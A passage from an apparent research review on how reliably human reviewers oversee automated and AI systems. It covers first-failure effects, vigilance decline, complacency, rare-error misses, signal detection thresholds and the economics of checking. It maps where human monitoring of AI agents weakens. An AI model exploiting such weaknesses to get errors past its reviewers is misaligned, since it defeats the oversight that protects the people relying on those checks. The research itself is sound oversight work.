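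*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* notes that researchers have not agreed on a takeover time that fits all situations. The one-second difference between first and second takeovers is therefore more informative than the average takeover time, because it comes from comparisons within single studies, which hold most other conditions constant. However, the second takeover sometimes repeated the scenario of the first, so drivers may have been faster because they already knew what to do.

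The average also excludes drivers who never respond, because they have no takeover time, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If more drivers fail to respond the first time than the second, the real gap is wider than one second. Published takeover times may also understate how long surprised drivers generally take, because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under more than one condition and so included takeovers that were not the driver's first.

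Louw and colleagues (2016) put 75 drivers through repeated events, some of them critical, and found that the drivers adapted where they looked as the events recurred. Drivers who crashed in the first critical event had moved their eyes erratically.

But a driver can look straight at a hazard and still hit it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, who supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed an obstacle, either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed with their eyes on the obstacle, despite explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it.

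Victor and colleagues conclude that those drivers failed to understand that they needed to act. Most of the students who had looked at every reading had a different problem, which was that they could not say what the readings showed. An approval screen that shows a reviewer a harmful command might not prevent either problem. The 28% does not measure the first-failure effect, though, because there is no later hazard to compare it with.

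### Expectation, trust and practice

After one failure, a person may expect another and look harder for it. They may also trust that system less and check its work more carefully. Or they may have learned from practice how to handle a failure. These explanations have different consequences for a safety case. If the benefit comes from practice, an experienced reviewer may keep it for a long time. If it depends on expecting an error soon, it could fade during a year without one. If it depends on distrust of one AI system, it may disappear when the company installs a new version.

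Practice surely helps in some experiments. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, a study of automation that fails without an alert, warns that participants who repeatedly meet the same few failures may become highly practised at responding to them. But practice is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The students in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues had already spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand, and had passed a test on it. Students who met an early failure also checked more when the aid was right. Among those who saw 20 correct diagnoses, students who had met an early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to verify them, compared with 92.0% for students who had not. Being better at dealing with a failure would not explain extra checking before the next one.

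Lower trust fits that behaviour better, but not perfectly. Students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking stayed nearly complete throughout. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of drivers, starts from the opposite prediction, that people monitor more closely right after a failure and then slowly relax as the automation works again. The students may have formed a habit that outlasted their distrust, or the two-hour session may have been too short for the habit to fade.

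There is also some direct evidence that expectation matters. Drivers responded about half a second faster when they could anticipate a request to take over, for instance because requests came on a schedule. That is roughly half of the gain from having taken over once before, so practice or lower trust would explain the rest. However, Zhang and colleagues found at most five studies that made this comparison, so the split is only suggestive.

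An experiment could separate the explanations by randomly assigning reviewers to five groups and giving each group a different experience before the review begins. Every reviewer would then check 500 correct outputs from an AI, followed by the same wrong output.

| Experience before the 500 correct outputs | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing (the baseline) |
| Researchers announce that the session will probably contain an error | Expectation |
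| Reviewers read about a mistake that the same AI made in other work | Trust |
| Reviewers practise on errors from a different AI, labelled as exercises | Practice |
| Reviewers meet an unannounced error from the same AI and learn of it | All three |

If the announcement alone reduced misses as much as a real error did, expectation would be enough to explain the effect. If only the practice group matched the group that met a real error, skill would be the better explanation. Expectation and trust are harder to separate, because someone who reads about an AI's mistake will also expect more mistakes. Researchers could add a group that reads about the mistake and is then told, truthfully, that a different AI will produce the 500 outputs. If these reviewers checked no more than the baseline group, distrust of the AI that made the mistake probably caused the extra checks.

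The researchers should also count false alarms, which would probably rise if reviewers had become more suspicious, but not necessarily if they had become more skilled. It would help to record how much reviewers check before the error appears and how long they take to act once they notice it. Practice might shorten the response time without making reviewers more likely to notice the error.

### Showing people failures in training

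If people do better once they have experienced a failure, an obvious remedy is to expose them to failures in training. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tried this with 24 engineering students, using an earlier version of the life-support simulation. They warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. All the students then worked through ten faults in training. For half of them, the aid failed to report two of the faults. The researchers asked these students to record every fault and gave them feedback, so that they knew what the aid had missed. For the other half, the aid reported all ten.

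Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, failed to report the 10th and 13th, and gave a wrong diagnosis of the 14th.

| What the aid did | Students who saw failures in training | Students who had only a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to report the 10th fault | 18% missed the fault | 80% missed the fault |
| Failed to report the 13th fault | 18% missed the fault | 22% missed the fault |
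| Misdiagnosed the 14th fault | About 74% accepted the diagnosis | About 74% accepted the diagnosis |

The training made a large difference to whether students caught the first unreported fault. Students who had seen such failures in training also looked at more readings while everything seemed normal, 19 a minute compared with 14 for the other students. Each group had only about a dozen students, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The test came soon after the training, so it does not show whether the benefit would last for months.

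The students who had only a warning also showed the largest first-failure effect in any of these experiments. Their miss rate fell from 80% on the first unreported fault to 22% on the second. The second fault was probably not easier, because the trained students' miss rate was 18% both times. Experiencing one real failure seems to have helped the untrained students about as much as training helped the others, whereas the warning alone had done little.

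The benefit probably depends on finding out about the failure. In the simulation, if nobody dealt with a fault, the capsule's readings moved further out of range, so students who missed it at first had a good chance of noticing it later. A reviewer who approves a harmful action may never find out, so the next error could surprise them as much as the first.

Training did not help students reject the wrong diagnosis. By then every student had worked through two faults that the aid failed to report, yet about three quarters still accepted its wrong diagnosis of the 14th fault. They had learned that the aid could miss a fault, but apparently not that it could misdiagnose one. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier study with the reverse result. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid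 reported no fault.

This conflicts somewhat with the pilot data, where an earlier failure seemed to help even if it involved a different system. Other differences between the pooled studies may partly explain the pilots' advantage, or a surprise in flight may make people alert to a wider range of failures than a missing alarm in a simulated control room does. If the narrower result holds for AI, a company would have to show its reviewers each kind of error it wants them to catch. An employee who trains on an agent's destructive database commands may learn to stop those but still approve an email that sends the same records to a stranger. Training can include only the errors somebody has already thought of, so an unfamiliar kind of error would still reach reviewers as a first failure.

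## Does checking get worse over a long run without errors?

If an AI makes a serious error once in 10,000 actions, its reviewer has plenty of time to get used to correct ones. In that time, the reviewer may become worse at detecting errors during a long watch (the vigilance decrement) and may also check the AI less because it has been reliable (automation complacency).

A vigilance decrement and learned trust work on different timescales, though people often confuse them. If an employee reviews an agent's commands for three hours on their first day and catches a smaller share of the bad ones as time passes, a vigilance decrement is the likelier cause, because the employee has had little time to learn to trust the agent. Six months later, the same employee may arrive fully rested and approve the first command of the morning without reading it. A break might restore the employee's attention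 on the first day, but it would not undo the trust built up over six months of seeing the agent get things right.

### Detection during a single session

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) traces research on vigilance to a 1944 British military report, in which radar operators detected fewer submarines after 30 minutes on watch and fewer aircraft after 45. Norman Mackworth then studied the problem in the laboratory by having Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Mackworth published the results in 1948 and recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes.

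The observers had no automated system to supervise. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) came closer to AI oversight by giving people one automation failure to catch in a 30-minute session. One group flew a simulated aircraft, keeping it on track, managing its fuel and monitoring its engines at the same time. A second group only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task.

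In the group with three tasks, more people caught the failure when it came in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10. The same was true of the simple visual task. But people who only monitored the engines did equally well early and late, so half an hour of watching does not always reduce detection.

Because there was only one failure, no earlier one could serve as a warning. But people who met the failure late had both watched for longer and seen the automation work properly for longer. The decline in the group with three tasks could therefore come from a vigilance decrement, complacency or both. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) has the same ambiguity in its finding that drivers became worse at detecting hazards over 40 minutes in a simulated self-driving car.

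### Checking a system that has been reliable

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, varied the automation's reliability. Forty people worked through four 30-minute sessions of a similar flight simulation. They did the tracking and fuel management tasks by hand while an automated routine dealt with system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which people had to catch themselves. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

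After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability detected far fewer of the routine's failures than people with varying reliability. The routine was consistently poor for some people in the constant group, so unchanging reliability may be enough to cause complacency, and the result does not show that high reliability alone causes it. When monitoring was the only task, the difference disappeared and people detected failures very well. This suggests that people neglect a predictable system mainly when something else needs their attention.

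*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) summarises later work by the same group. People who were also doing a tracking task and managing fuel detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they monitored by hand, but fewer than 40% when they supervised an automated monitor, so the miss rate more than doubled.

Experiments conflict on whether people detect failures better when they do a task by hand or when they monitor automation. In a 1977 study of 15 professional pilots landing a simulator, the pilots missed failures only when they were steering the affected axis by hand, and never when the autopilot was controlling it. Kessel and Wickens repeatedly found the reverse with a simpler tracking task. Gawron calls this research sparse and contradictory, but favours an explanation that William Rouse proposed in 1981. Rouse suggested that doing a task by hand helps people detect failures if it gives them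 useful cues and leaves them enough attention to use those cues, but otherwise just adds work.

Most of these systems failed far more often than a company would accept from an AI agent. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested more realistic levels of reliability. People flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, and the researchers also checked whether they caught a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic reliability "severely impaired" monitoring, which also got worse as people gained experience with the system and when the monitoring task was harder. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, appears to describe the same two studies. It adds that people who reported more trust in automation monitored it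 less well.

However, a run of correct outputs does not always make people check less. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey asked 36 people to run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. An automated system made 144 diagnoses, all of them correct, and people could check each one against the raw data. Those who worked alone fully checked 112 of the 144 on average, and checked slightly more as time went on. Likewise, students in the life-support simulation were no more likely to accept a first wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. In both experiments, people knew the automation was imperfect and had instructions to check it. Such instructions may keep people checking for an hour or two, but are much less certain to do so for months.

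### Noticing that a system has become less reliable

If an AI gets worse after an update, reviewers who have learned to trust the old version may be slow to notice. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how far reliability has to fall before people report it. Sixty people inspected phone screens for scratches with an automated aid that was initially right 75% or 90% of the time. After at least 60 practice trials, they checked 100 more outputs and pressed a button if they thought the aid had become less reliable. In each scenario, its reliability either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points, without any alert.

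| | Aid was right 75% of the time | Aid was right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Fall needed for a 50% chance of a report within 100 outputs | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |
| Resulting increase in errors | About a tenth | Nearly half |
| Chance of a report if reliability had not fallen | About 31% | About 9% |

The last row comes from the statistical model that Tan and colleagues fitted. In that model, people who started with the weaker aid were also much more likely to report a fall that had not happened. Their lower threshold therefore partly reflects response bias, and does not prove that they could see the fall more clearly. In fact, reports from people who started with the better aid rose more steeply with the size of the fall.

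These participants saw many errors and knew that reliability might fall, as it did in two thirds of the scenarios. By contrast, if 1 in 10,000 of an agent's actions is wrong, a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each action would come across an error only about once every eight working days. If an update tripled the error rate, one would appear about every two and a half working days. Even a reviewer who caught every error might need weeks to be sure that the rate had risen, and one who missed half of them would need longer.

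### Depleted attention, boredom or saved effort

Psychologists disagree about why detection falls. According to resource theory, sustained attention is hard work and gradually uses up a limited supply of mental resources. Wohleber (2019) applies this theory to people supervising several drones in *Vigilance and Automation*. Buckley (2016) contrasts resource theory with the view that monotonous tasks stimulate people too little, so their minds wander or they start to respond automatically.

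Neither theory fully explains the results of Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment. Boredom could explain the decline on the simple visual task, and overload could explain it in the group with three tasks. Perhaps both occur, and people who only monitored the engines had enough to do to stay alert but not enough to tire them.

A third possibility is that people reasonably save effort. Suppose a reviewer has seen *n* correct outputs and no errors. A simple rule from probability theory, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance that the next output is wrong as

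1 / (*n* + 2).

After 20 correct outputs, the estimated chance of an error is about 4.5%. After 1,000, it is about 0.1%. If a check takes one minute and always works, and a missed error takes the reviewer 500 minutes to repair, checking is worthwhile only while the chance of an error is above 1 in 500. The reviewer would therefore stop after about 500 correct outputs. But if the company loses 50,000 minutes to the same error, it would want the checks to continue for about 50,000 outputs. Stopping earlier may look careless to the company but be sensible for a reviewer who bears only a small part of the loss.

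*Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence that people adjust their monitoring to the risk they expect. Participants in simulated air traffic control used automation that failed only once, and the researchers told them how reliable to expect it to be. They were better at detecting the failure when they expected reliability to be low, although they had not experienced any difference in reliability. Boredom and depleted attention do not easily explain that result. But participants also came to trust the automation more as time passed without a failure, so the instructions were not the only influence on them.

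Each explanation suggests a different remedy. Rest should help if attention runs out, and more varied work should help if people are bored. If reviewers are saving effort, a company would have to change the consequences they face for missing an error, make checks quicker or convince them that errors are more likely than they think.

### The dispute over real work

Most evidence for the vigilance decrement comes from laboratories, where missing a signal harms nobody. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 studies of the decrement in Medline, a database of medical research, but found only four that examined it in real work. The 1944 radar report found a clear decline. A later study of 16 radar operators and a study of airport baggage screeners found no decline, and a Norwegian study of breast screening found a small one.

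Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then analysed mammograms from more than a million women in England, which 360 experts had read. The share of cancers that the experts detected did not change significantly as they read up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. False alarms became less common. The experts recalled 4.66% of women for more tests at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th woman, while their average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55.

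In part of the data, two experts read the same batch in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on. Differences between the women who came early and late in a batch therefore do not explain these changes.

The data on missed cancers are compatible with no decline in detection, but also with a decline large enough to matter in a safety case. For every five additional women, the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, that amounts to a fall in the odds of about 8%, with an interval from a fall of 21% to a rise of 3%. Over 100 women, the estimated fall is about 4%, close to the 5% fall in detected cancers in Norway, so the two studies may differ more in whether they count the fall as an effect than in its size.

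The findings also depend on what counts as a decrement. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, a reanalysis of six laboratory studies of radiology, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) defined it as either catching a smaller share of abnormal cases or clearing a larger share of normal ones. By that definition, the English experts showed a decrement, because they cleared more healthy women as the session went on. The 2024 paper instead describes this as an improvement, and suggests that experts search for less time and become less willing to report a cancer. In England, the recalls this avoided were mostly false alarms. Where readers already recall few people, the same shift might cause more missed cancers.

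### What carries over to a code reviewer

An engineer reviewing an AI's code is more like a mammogram reader than a radar operator. The code stays on the screen, so a moment's inattention need not cause a miss. The reviewer can also spend longer on a difficult change and decide when to take a break. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that these features, along with experts' motivation to find disease, help explain why they saw no decline among mammogram readers. A code reviewer who works under these conditions may not need to worry much about how long a session lasts.

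But a reviewer can lose control of the pace if an agent writes code faster than people can read it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, studied airport screeners at work for four months. The screeners' performance showed little sign of declining over time when bags arrived at a low or medium rate, but it did decline when the rate was high. Someone watching an agent's actions scroll past in real time is closer to the radar operator, because an error may be gone before the person looks.

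An expert can sometimes sense within a quarter of a second that an image is abnormal, but a code reviewer may have to follow the logic through several files before noticing a fault. Code reviewers who sped up by a quarter, as the mammogram readers did, might therefore miss more.

The mammogram study also doesn't measure automation complacency, because the experts were not checking the work of a machine they had learned to trust. About 1 woman in 100 had cancer, so an expert who read 200 women's mammograms would typically see two cases. Rarity itself affects how often people miss cases, separately from how long they have been watching. The flight simulations are the better guide to complacency. Like the people in them, a code reviewer usually has other work to do and supervises a system that behaves much the same from day to day.

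### What an hour-long test cannot measure

At 20 seconds per action, a reviewer checks 180 actions in an hour and about 75,000 in three months. An hour-long test may reveal some of the decline within a session, since both Mackworth's observers and the people in the 1993 experiment got worse within half an hour. But it cannot show how the same reviewers would check after months of correct outputs. A full-day test would tell the developer more about the effects of tiredness, but little more about the effects of reviewers coming to trust the system.

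A developer also cannot safely extrapolate from the laboratory evidence. The people in the 1993 experiment spent two hours in total with the automation, and those in Bailey and Scerbo's work had three sessions. The same result in the first hour is compatible with checking that levels off after the first few days, continues to decline for months, or recovers whenever someone finds an error.

A safety case that cites an hour-long test should therefore limit its oversight claim to reviewers who are new to the system, or add evidence from reviewers who have used it for months. Otherwise, the test reviewers' limited exposure to the system is an undercutting defeater, because even if the measured miss rate is accurate, it doesn't establish the miss rate in long-term use.

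### Breaks, rotation and varied reliability

European rules limit airport screeners, who watch for rare threats, to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, call this limit a precaution without clear evidence behind it. In their hour-long simulated task, screeners who worked without breaks performed as well as those who took a 10-minute break every 20 minutes. In the later airport study, screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks detected as many simulated threats as those who kept to 20 minutes.

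Breaks usually reduce the decline in performance in laboratory tasks. In the English mammogram data, experts recalled more women after a break but did not detect significantly more cancers. This is a reason to let reviewers who set their own pace choose their breaks, rather than impose a fixed schedule.

Rotation brings in a fresh person, so it should help wherever breaks do. But rotation would do little about complacency if the replacement has also spent months watching the same AI succeed. Adding a second reviewer can lead each person to check less. In the chemical plant experiment, Cymek and colleagues told some people that a partner was checking the same diagnoses. Those people fully checked 85 of the 144 diagnoses on average, compared with 112 for people working alone, and their checking declined over the session. Together, each pair covered 125, not significantly more than one person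 working alone.

The 1993 experiment suggests that varying the system's reliability would help, but no company would want to make its AI worse to do this. A company could instead add seeded errors at an uneven rate, provided that its software blocks any that a reviewer approves. Participants in the experiment worked with varying reliability for at most two hours, so the benefit over months is uncertain.

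An easier measure is to tell reviewers when an error is more likely, for instance when an agent is working in an unfamiliar part of the code. The results of Bowden and colleagues suggest that reviewers would then check those changes more carefully, but would be more likely to miss an error in work that the company had led them to think was safe.

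## Do reviewers miss errors because errors are rare?

Reviewers at work usually face both rare errors and long exposure to correct outputs, so it is hard to tell which causes them to miss an error. Researchers separate the two by having people search for the same kind of target and varying how often it appears. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that each image in these experiments stays on the screen until the person answers, whereas the signals in the older vigilance experiments came and went. People still miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect.

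Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner described the effect in 2005, using a search task somewhat like airport luggage screening. *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning* (Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown, 2013) reports that their volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found similar miss rates when people looked for tools among pictures of everyday objects: 10% when tools appeared 50% of the time, 19% at 10% and 31% at 2%.

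Training does not seem to stop people from missing a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues tested newly trained airport screeners in 2013 and found this effect. Mammogram readers, cervical cancer screeners and drivers watching for hazards show it as well.

The results look worse at still lower frequencies. Mitroff and Biggs analysed data from a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items in luggage. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so frequency may not explain the whole gap. But players missed most of the rarest items even though they saw illegal items of some kind far more often, which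 fits the idea from the pilot studies that people catch a failure more easily when they expect that kind of failure.

### Known cancers in an ordinary workload

The most useful evidence for a safety case comes from people doing their real jobs. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital over nine months. Half showed a cancer, and all carried fictitious names and records. They were added slowly enough that the share of women with cancer in the workload rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. No radiologist reported noticing an added case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory in about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

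The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers, and seven were found by all six. The images therefore contained enough information for an expert to find the cancer.

The laboratory differed from the clinic in more than the frequency of cancer, and radiologists may read differently when they know they are being tested. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have favoured the clinic, where the patients seemed real. They say they could not hold everything else constant because radiologists would have noticed at once if half of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory test at a realistic frequency would have required thousands of normal mammograms. There were also only 50 cancers, so a measured miss rate of 30% is compatible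 with a true rate of about 19% to 44%.

An earlier experiment that seems to contradict this one does not show that the miss rate stays constant as disease becomes rarer. In 2003, Gur and colleagues varied the frequency of disease in a laboratory and found no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. They measured accuracy as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen diseased case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. If radiologists became equally less suspicious of every case, the order of the cases would stay the same and so would the area, but more diseased cases would fall below the level of suspicion at which a radiologist acts. Evans and colleagues point out that Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that confidence ratings had changed with frequency in a way that fits this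 explanation. The 2003 result is still good evidence that rarity does not make disease harder to tell from health.

### A higher threshold for saying "error"

Signal detection theory makes the distinction precise. Suppose a reviewer's impression of how wrong an output looks is a number. These numbers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for correct outputs and on *d′* for errors. The number *d′* is the reviewer's sensitivity. The reviewer says "error" whenever the impression exceeds a threshold.

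An ideal observer, who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, sets the threshold at

*d′*/2 + (1/*d′*) × ln[(share correct / share wrong) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)].

If *d′* is 2, half of the outputs are wrong, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, then the logarithm is zero and the threshold is 1. An error exceeds this threshold 84% of the time. If only 1% of outputs are wrong, the odds of 99 to 1 raise the threshold to 3.3. This is well above the average error, so the observer catches only about 10% of errors.

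| Share of outputs that are wrong | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Errors caught | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 | 84% | 16% |

The observer in the third row is just as good at telling errors from correct outputs as the one in the first. Raising the threshold is sensible when a miss is as bad as a false alarm, because a threshold of 1 would lead to a wrong judgement on 16% of all outputs, compared with about 1% at the higher threshold. When a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the two ratios in the formula cancel and the observer again catches 84% of errors. Among 10,000 outputs, the observer would catch 84 of the 100 errors but also stop about 1,570 correct outputs. If 1 output in 10,000 is wrong, a miss would have to be 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm for the observer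 to catch 84% of errors. If the two were equally bad, the observer would catch fewer than 1 error in 6,000.

People raise their thresholds, but not quite as far as an ideal observer would. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.06% as targets became rarer. Together with the miss rates, these figures imply that sensitivity stayed at about 3.7 at all three target frequencies, while the threshold rose about three quarters as far as an ideal observer's would have.

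*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one were 1.8 standard deviations higher, a very large effect, while their sensitivity did not change significantly. Thresholds rose more when the gap between the low and high frequencies was larger, and professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be too high. Most of the low frequencies were between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%, where many AI errors would lie.

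### Whether people learn that errors are rare

The threshold also rose more when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues therefore warn that laboratory studies may overstate the effect for jobs in which people seldom learn whether they were right. They cite a study of blood cells in which neither experts nor novices shifted their thresholds without feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even call more things targets as real targets become rare.

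Reviewers of AI often get little feedback, which could weaken this effect, but the effect does not always depend on feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave participants no feedback, and misses still tripled when targets were rare, although participants were told how rare the targets would be. Employees can learn how rare errors are from colleagues or from the AI developer's published error rates. They may also get one-sided feedback. If a reviewer blocks a harmless action, whoever wanted it will probably complain, but a missed error can stay hidden for months. That imbalance alone might teach a reviewer to object less.

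### Stopping the search too soon

A reviewer can also miss an error by giving up before reaching it. Caruso and colleagues describe a second threshold, which sets how long a person searches before deciding that there is nothing to find. People look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, where answers took less than three seconds on average, people answered about a quarter of a second faster on the images leading up to a miss than on those leading up to a hit.

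Stopping a review early could matter more for long outputs than for pictures. If a change to a program spans 12 files and the reviewer stops after eight, they miss every error in the last four, however suspicious it would have looked.

Some of these misses are slips of the hand. In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff let half of their participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. With corrections, these people missed 4%, 10% and 10% of targets at the three frequencies, instead of 8%, 19% and 27%. They had apparently seen many of the targets but pressed "absent" out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity may not be a general cause of high miss rates. But each of their groups had only ten people, and in 2009 Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied with evidence that people often miss some kinds of rare target even when they can correct themselves. Still, a short delay between approval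 and execution would be an easy way to let a reviewer take back a hasty click.

Making people slow down has worked less well. In a 2007 study by Wolfe and colleagues, penalties for very fast answers made people slower, but they still missed many rare targets. They may have spent the extra time waiting instead of searching, or their attention may have been elsewhere. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

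### Remedies in a labelling operation

Companies that train AI systems often pay people to label rare things, such as fraud or diseased cells, and rarity distorts the labels. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, first looked at earlier laboratory data from students who classified white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them. Miss rates fell and false alarms rose as cancerous cells became more common.

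Taking the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate at 10% prevalence. If each person is more likely than not to miss a cell, adding voters makes the majority more likely to miss it. A second or third reviewer is therefore weak protection when the rarity of errors has made every reviewer need more evidence before flagging one.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a commercial labelling platform, where users compete for small cash prizes. Two thirds of the images were ordinary work, and in every group 20% of those showed a cancerous cell. The other third had known answers, and users received feedback on them. The researchers showed cancerous cells in either 20% or 50% of these feedback images. They also asked some users for a yes or no answer and others for a probability.

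When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, individuals missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells in their ordinary work. They missed fewer and raised more false alarms when half of the feedback images were cancerous, although the ordinary work was the same. The researchers also combined nine people's answers for each image. The table shows three versions of the results for users whose feedback images were 20% cancerous.

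| How the researchers combined nine people's answers | Cancerous cells missed |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no votes | 28% |
| Probabilities, after correcting each person's bias separately | About 55% |
| The same, after also correcting the group's average | About 9% |

The final correction uses the images with known answers to estimate how far the group's average is from the truth. For instance, when the group put the chance of cancer between about 29% and 43%, roughly three quarters of the cells were cancerous. A fitted curve raises such averages above 50%, so the cells count as cancerous. False alarms stayed at about 3%. Correcting each person separately made things worse, perhaps because each had seen too few images with known answers for a reliable correction.

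A company could copy the balanced feedback by seeding errors into a reviewer's work and revealing the answers afterwards. The statistical correction is harder to transfer because it needed nine opinions on each item and a stock of known errors, whereas an agent's action often has one reviewer. It also works only if reviewers felt some suspicion and reported it, and someone who never opened the relevant file would have none to report. Errors at a frequency of one in five are also still far from rare.

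Other experiments also suggest that showing people more targets helps them detect targets but increases false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they increased false alarms too. Madhavan and colleagues trained students on simulated luggage and then tested them with unfamiliar weapons in 20% of bags. Students who had seen a weapon in every training bag found more weapons in the test, but they also raised false alarms on 42% of harmless bags, compared with 2% for students who had seen weapons in 20% of training bags. In another experiment, where every group saw the same number of weapons in training, the advantage in detection disappeared but the extra false alarms remained.

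*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) added known targets to a search and told people afterwards whether they had found them. People then missed fewer rare targets, but the benefit depended on how often the known targets were of the same kind. Training on failures in the life-support simulation had a similarly narrow benefit.

### When checking is worth the effort

Even a reviewer who could find every error may have little reason to look for one, like the reviewer in the earlier example who stopped checking after about 500 correct outputs. The general rule is that checking pays only if

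error rate × cost of an escaped error > cost of checking.

If a check takes 27 minutes and an escaped error costs 600 minutes to put right, the break-even error rate is 4.5%.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) extends this reasoning to partial checks. In one example, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error if there is one, a repair takes 10 minutes, and an error that escapes wastes 600 minutes. Longer checks find more errors, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. The best policy is to skip checking when fewer than about 0.85% of outputs are wrong. Above that rate, the reviewer should check just long enough that about 0.85% of outputs still go out with an error, whatever the AI's error rate. Under this policy, the reviewer misses a larger share of the errors as the AI improves.

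| AI's error rate | Minutes spent checking | Errors missed | Outputs that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 8% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 42% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 100% | 0.5% |

Suppose a developer measures the 8% miss rate and then releases a better version of the AI, with an error rate of 2%. Multiplying the two figures gives an estimate that about 0.17% of outputs will contain errors the reviewer missed. In this model the true share is still 0.85%, five times as high, because the reviewer has cut back on checking.

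Lijo tested the break-even reasoning on an AI reviewer that checked figures in short business briefs against company filings. The reviewer checked more when its prompt gave a higher error rate, but the change was all or nothing and came close to the break-even point. When the prompt gave a tenth of the true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when the rate was accurate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. People may respond more gradually, and they are also motivated by things that a calculation in minutes leaves out, such as pride in their work or fear of blame.

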